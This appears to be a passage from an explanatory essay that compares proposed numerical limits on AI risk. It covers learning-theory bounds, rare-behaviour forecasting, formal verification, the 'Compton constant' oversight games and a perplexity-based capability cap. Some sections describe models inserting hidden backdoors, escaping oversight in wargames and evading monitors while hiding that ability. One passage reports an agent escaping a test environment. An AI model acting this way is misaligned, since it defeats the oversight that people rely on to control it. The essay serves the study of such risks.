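The human brain's power use also makes a useful physical limit look less promising. A brain uses about 20 watts, so no law of physics prevents something with a person's abilities from running on that little power. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

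Even a much tighter limit on computing would not restrict what a network aims at. A chess program that scores every possible move and plays the one with the highest score will play the worst move it can find if a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the scores. Both versions use the same energy and number of operations. The physicists at Los Alamos could use conservation of energy because the harm they feared needed energy to spread, but no comparable quantity separates a helpful plan from a harmful one.

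Several researchers have proposed substitutes for a physical limit. Some are theorems, some are fitted curves, and one is a rule that companies would have to agree to follow.

### Bounds from learning theory

Mathematicians can prove limits on how badly a trained network will do on examples it has not seen. The best-known family of these results is PAC-Bayes, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

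Before training, choose a distribution P that gives a probability to every network you might end up with. Training on n examples then produces a distribution Q, which may put nearly all its weight on one network. If the examples are independent and all come from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

Here r(Q) is the average error rate on the training examples, and R(Q) is the average error rate on new ones. KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved Q away from P. The bound limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on training examples. This limit grows with how much the network learned from the data and shrinks as the amount of data increases.

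For a single network that fits in a compressed file of C bits, KL is about 0.69 × C. If a network has a billion 16-bit weights and trains on a million examples, the square root is about 74, so the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is below 7,400 per cent. Mathematicians call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent anyway. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes this to the immense number of weights. To bring the square root down to 0.1, the whole network would have to fit into 3.6 kilobytes, about two pages of text.

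Researchers have made progress on generalization bounds for neural networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces this progress from a 2017 bound for a three-layer network that read handwritten digits to a bound of 40.9 per cent on the error rate of MobileViT, a compact network that classifies photographs. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave bounds for language models, but only for compressed versions of the early model GPT-2, and these versions wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) gave bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights by counting each token, rather than each document, as an example.

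Counting tokens helps because it lowers the square root in the bound, by a rough calculation to about 0.16 for a model with 70 billion weights compressed to 2 bits each and trained on 2 trillion tokens. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the actual proofs need different mathematics, but the trade-off is similar. The bound applies to the compressed model and may not hold for the original that people use.

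A good choice of P can also tighten the bound. Suppose a company keeps the weights fixed and uses 1,000 examples to choose a prompt of 100 tokens. If P treats all 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely, the bound guarantees only that the error rate on new examples will be at most 76 percentage points higher than on those 1,000. If P favours fluent text and gives each token in the prompt a probability of about 1 in 20, that limit falls to 39 points.

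These guarantees hold, but only for new examples from the same source as the old ones. A bound proved on ordinary conversations no longer applies when the model starts running a company's servers, which is when people most want one. The theorem also limits only the average error, so a model with a 1 per cent error rate could make all its errors in the cases that matter most. For language models, an error is usually a wrong guess about the next token, so a network that perfectly predicts a murderer's lines in a novel has made no error.

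### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

Suppose a company sends a model 1,000 requests for help with a dangerous chemical, and the model refuses them all. By the rule of three, it could still fail 3 million times in a billion requests.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from the same test. A language model picks its words partly at random, so researchers can calculate how likely a request was to produce a harmful answer even if it didn't. They call this the elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most requests and much larger for a few, and the forecast depends on how fast the largest probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

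The method uses extreme value statistics, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers plot −ln(−ln p), where p is the elicitation probability, against the rarity of requests with that probability, on a logarithmic scale. The points for the most dangerous requests should fall close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to rarer requests.

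For example, suppose one request in 10 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹², one in 100 above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step. Three more steps at that rate give a probability of about 2.6 per cent for the worst request in a million. A tester who had never seen a harmful answer could then expect the worst of a million requests to produce one about once in 40 tries.

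The researchers checked their forecasts against sets of requests up to a thousand times as large as the one they started from. In one check, they predicted how often requests would exceed a given probability when none in the test had, and the forecasts worked well in every setting they tried. A rival method that assumed a log-normal distribution slightly underestimated the most dangerous requests and so greatly underestimated how common they were. The accuracy of the forecasts therefore depends on choosing the right shape for the tail of the distribution.

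This method is the closest thing in AI to the FAA's count of engine shutdowns, because it turns near misses into a rate that testers can measure. It is still an extrapolation, though researchers tested it over the range they wanted to cover. It assumes that later requests resemble the tested ones, and people looking for a model's weak points will deliberately send requests that don't. Testers must also specify the behaviour in advance. A model that turned harmful only after a certain date would show no rising tail beforehand, just as the program that failed on 29 February showed no sign of trouble before that day.

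### Proofs about a model of the world

In formal verification, engineers prove that a program meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking each step. Such a proof can cover every input, including those no tester would think of.

In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. They assumed that the processor would behave as they had described it. In 2018 other researchers announced Spectre, a flaw that lets many processors leak secrets through tiny differences in timing. The proof was correct but gave no protection against Spectre, because the description of the processor left out timing, just as the Castle Bravo calculations left out a lithium reaction.

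*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes guarantees of this sort for AI systems, each with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The world model can leave out a great deal, but it should include every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, overestimate danger rather than underestimate it.

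A safety proof is attractive largely because people can rely on it without knowing the AI's goals. An untrusted AI could write a program to control a power station, together with a proof that the program is safe. People would need to trust the world model, the specification and the proof checker, which can be a small, well-studied program.

Proofs are also becoming much easier to find, because AI systems now write many proofs that a computer can check. An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis can probably prove a good deal about ordinary software. But a proof about a power station relies on a description of the station, which may not match the station itself. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because mathematicians define the numbers their theorems are about.

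*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a plan by researchers from universities, companies and governments, says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also suggests having AI systems turn part of what they have learned into verified code. It illustrates the limits of this approach with a physicist who can write down a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which they recognise their own mother.

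Critics doubt that the idea can address the dangers people fear most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world completely or accurately enough to turn them into strong guarantees about it. For instance, nobody has equations for how a paragraph will affect its reader, so there is no basis for proving that a chatbot will never manipulate anyone. Supporters can reply that good models exist for many useful systems, such as pumps and power grids. That seems right, so the approach suits an AI with a narrow job better than one that talks to everybody.

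AI systems could get around the shortage by learning their world models from experience. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a simplified model as they go, measure its error, and detect when reality departs from it. This could extend proofs to many more settings. But these models are fitted to data, so a proof holds only as far as the model matches reality, and detecting a mismatch helps only if there is still time to act.

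### Tegmark's Compton constant

In the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Max Tegmark proposes that AI companies should calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, before releasing one. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the newspaper. His own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

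With three of his students, Tegmark had also published a way to estimate such a number. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is usually the weaker AI, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They give every model an Elo rating in each role, as chess federations do for players. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

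1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. They fitted lines to four games that resemble oversight more closely.

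| Game | The Guard's task | As models become more capable | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Guards improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only Guards improve | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Only Guards improve | 9.4% |

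The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time.

The 400-point gap is the difference in general ability between the first trusted Guard and the last Houdini. Oversight can cross it in steps, with each Guard overseeing a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both gain one point in the game for each point of general ability. A single step across the gap then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 per cent of the time each, or 58 per cent together. With three steps the total drops to 56 per cent, because every step has to work. The success rates in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

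If companies repeat this process, the overall chance of failure grows. With one attempt a year and a 10 per cent chance of losing control each time, the chance of still being in control falls below half after about six and a half years.

This argument has the same form as the Trinity one, but its inputs are not known to be conservative. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller replaced the number they did not know with one that was deliberately too high. Engels and colleagues fitted curves to games between models from 2025 or earlier that were instructed to deceive, and nobody knows whether these games make oversight look harder or easier than it will be. In Backdoor Code, for example, the more capable Houdinis wrote more working backdoors but did not hide them any better. In Wargames, another model decided whether the AI had escaped, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.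 Their calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a fault in one trusted model could easily pass to the next.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and say their method could estimate the Compton constant once researchers apply it to realistic settings. Tegmark's 90 per cent is close to the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, but these games cannot support it as a forecast about superintelligence. The historical figure for Compton's limit is also uncertain. Engels and colleagues give 3 in 100,000, ten times what Pearl Buck printed, and the Guardian gives one in three million.

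### A limit like a reactor's

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues that developers should have to show that their systems' risk is below a stated limit, based on what society should accept, as builders of nuclear reactors must. According to Engels and colleagues, the American limit for serious damage to a reactor's core is one in 10,000 per year. Russell would set a much stricter limit for human extinction.

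Reactor engineers can work towards such a figure by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, known from long use. Nobody has listed the parts of a network's goals, let alone measured how often they fail. A network's clean record would be far too short to support even the reactor limit, as the Soviet reactors' record was.

The stricter limits are even harder to meet because the safety argument itself may be flawed. Suppose the limit is a one in 100 million chance of catastrophe, and a developer's safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The developer would then also have to show that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 100,000 if the argument is flawed. Few people would be that confident about a system more capable than they are.

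Russell's standard sets a target and leaves developers to work out how to meet it. If none can, the standard works as a ban. It would at least replace terms such as "low" and "very low" with a figure that outsiders could dispute.

### A cap that companies would choose

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on ability instead of risk. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

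Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check it, or set a penalty for ignoring it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That may be too harsh for an opening offer, but an adjustable limit restrains a company only if someone outside the company decides when to change it.

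The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, so progress in prediction is the progress to track. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also published the company's own scores.

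Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's, but objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, and much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan's case uses OpenAI's models, with Anthropic's own score for general capability, as Faisal reports:

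| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A safety limit needs an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but according to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give only a lower bound.

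Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, explains that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A cap on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models.

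Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the same would hold, especially once a cap had left companies with no way to improve except at fixed perplexity.

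Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different data and divide text into tokens differently, but still finds the measure useful. He also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator could therefore measure a model's score exactly without knowing the score at which models become dangerous.

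Kaplan would track three things besides loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to alignment, because Anthropic's safety case depends on its models not having it. It may also be the hardest to measure, since a model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability.

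Unlike conservation of energy, which binds everyone, a cap binds only the companies that keep to it. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But a cap could do for AI what the FAA's stages did for twin-engine airliners. If each new model is only slightly more capable than one that people have already studied, the continuity argument has to hold across a smaller difference in capability.

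A cap works only if it limits the right quantity. At Oppau, the powder became more dangerous while its share of nitrate stayed the same. Similarly, o1 and o3 showed no advance over GPT-4o when measured by perplexity, although they were a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering.

The steps must also leave time to study each model. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham, a fellow contributor at METR, to fit lines to OpenAI's figures. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes from the way OpenAI measured the loss, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. If the acceleration is real, a step that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario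 Amodei, has proposed a rule under which a company that trains a model that advances the frontier would wait for a set period before using it to develop stronger AI.
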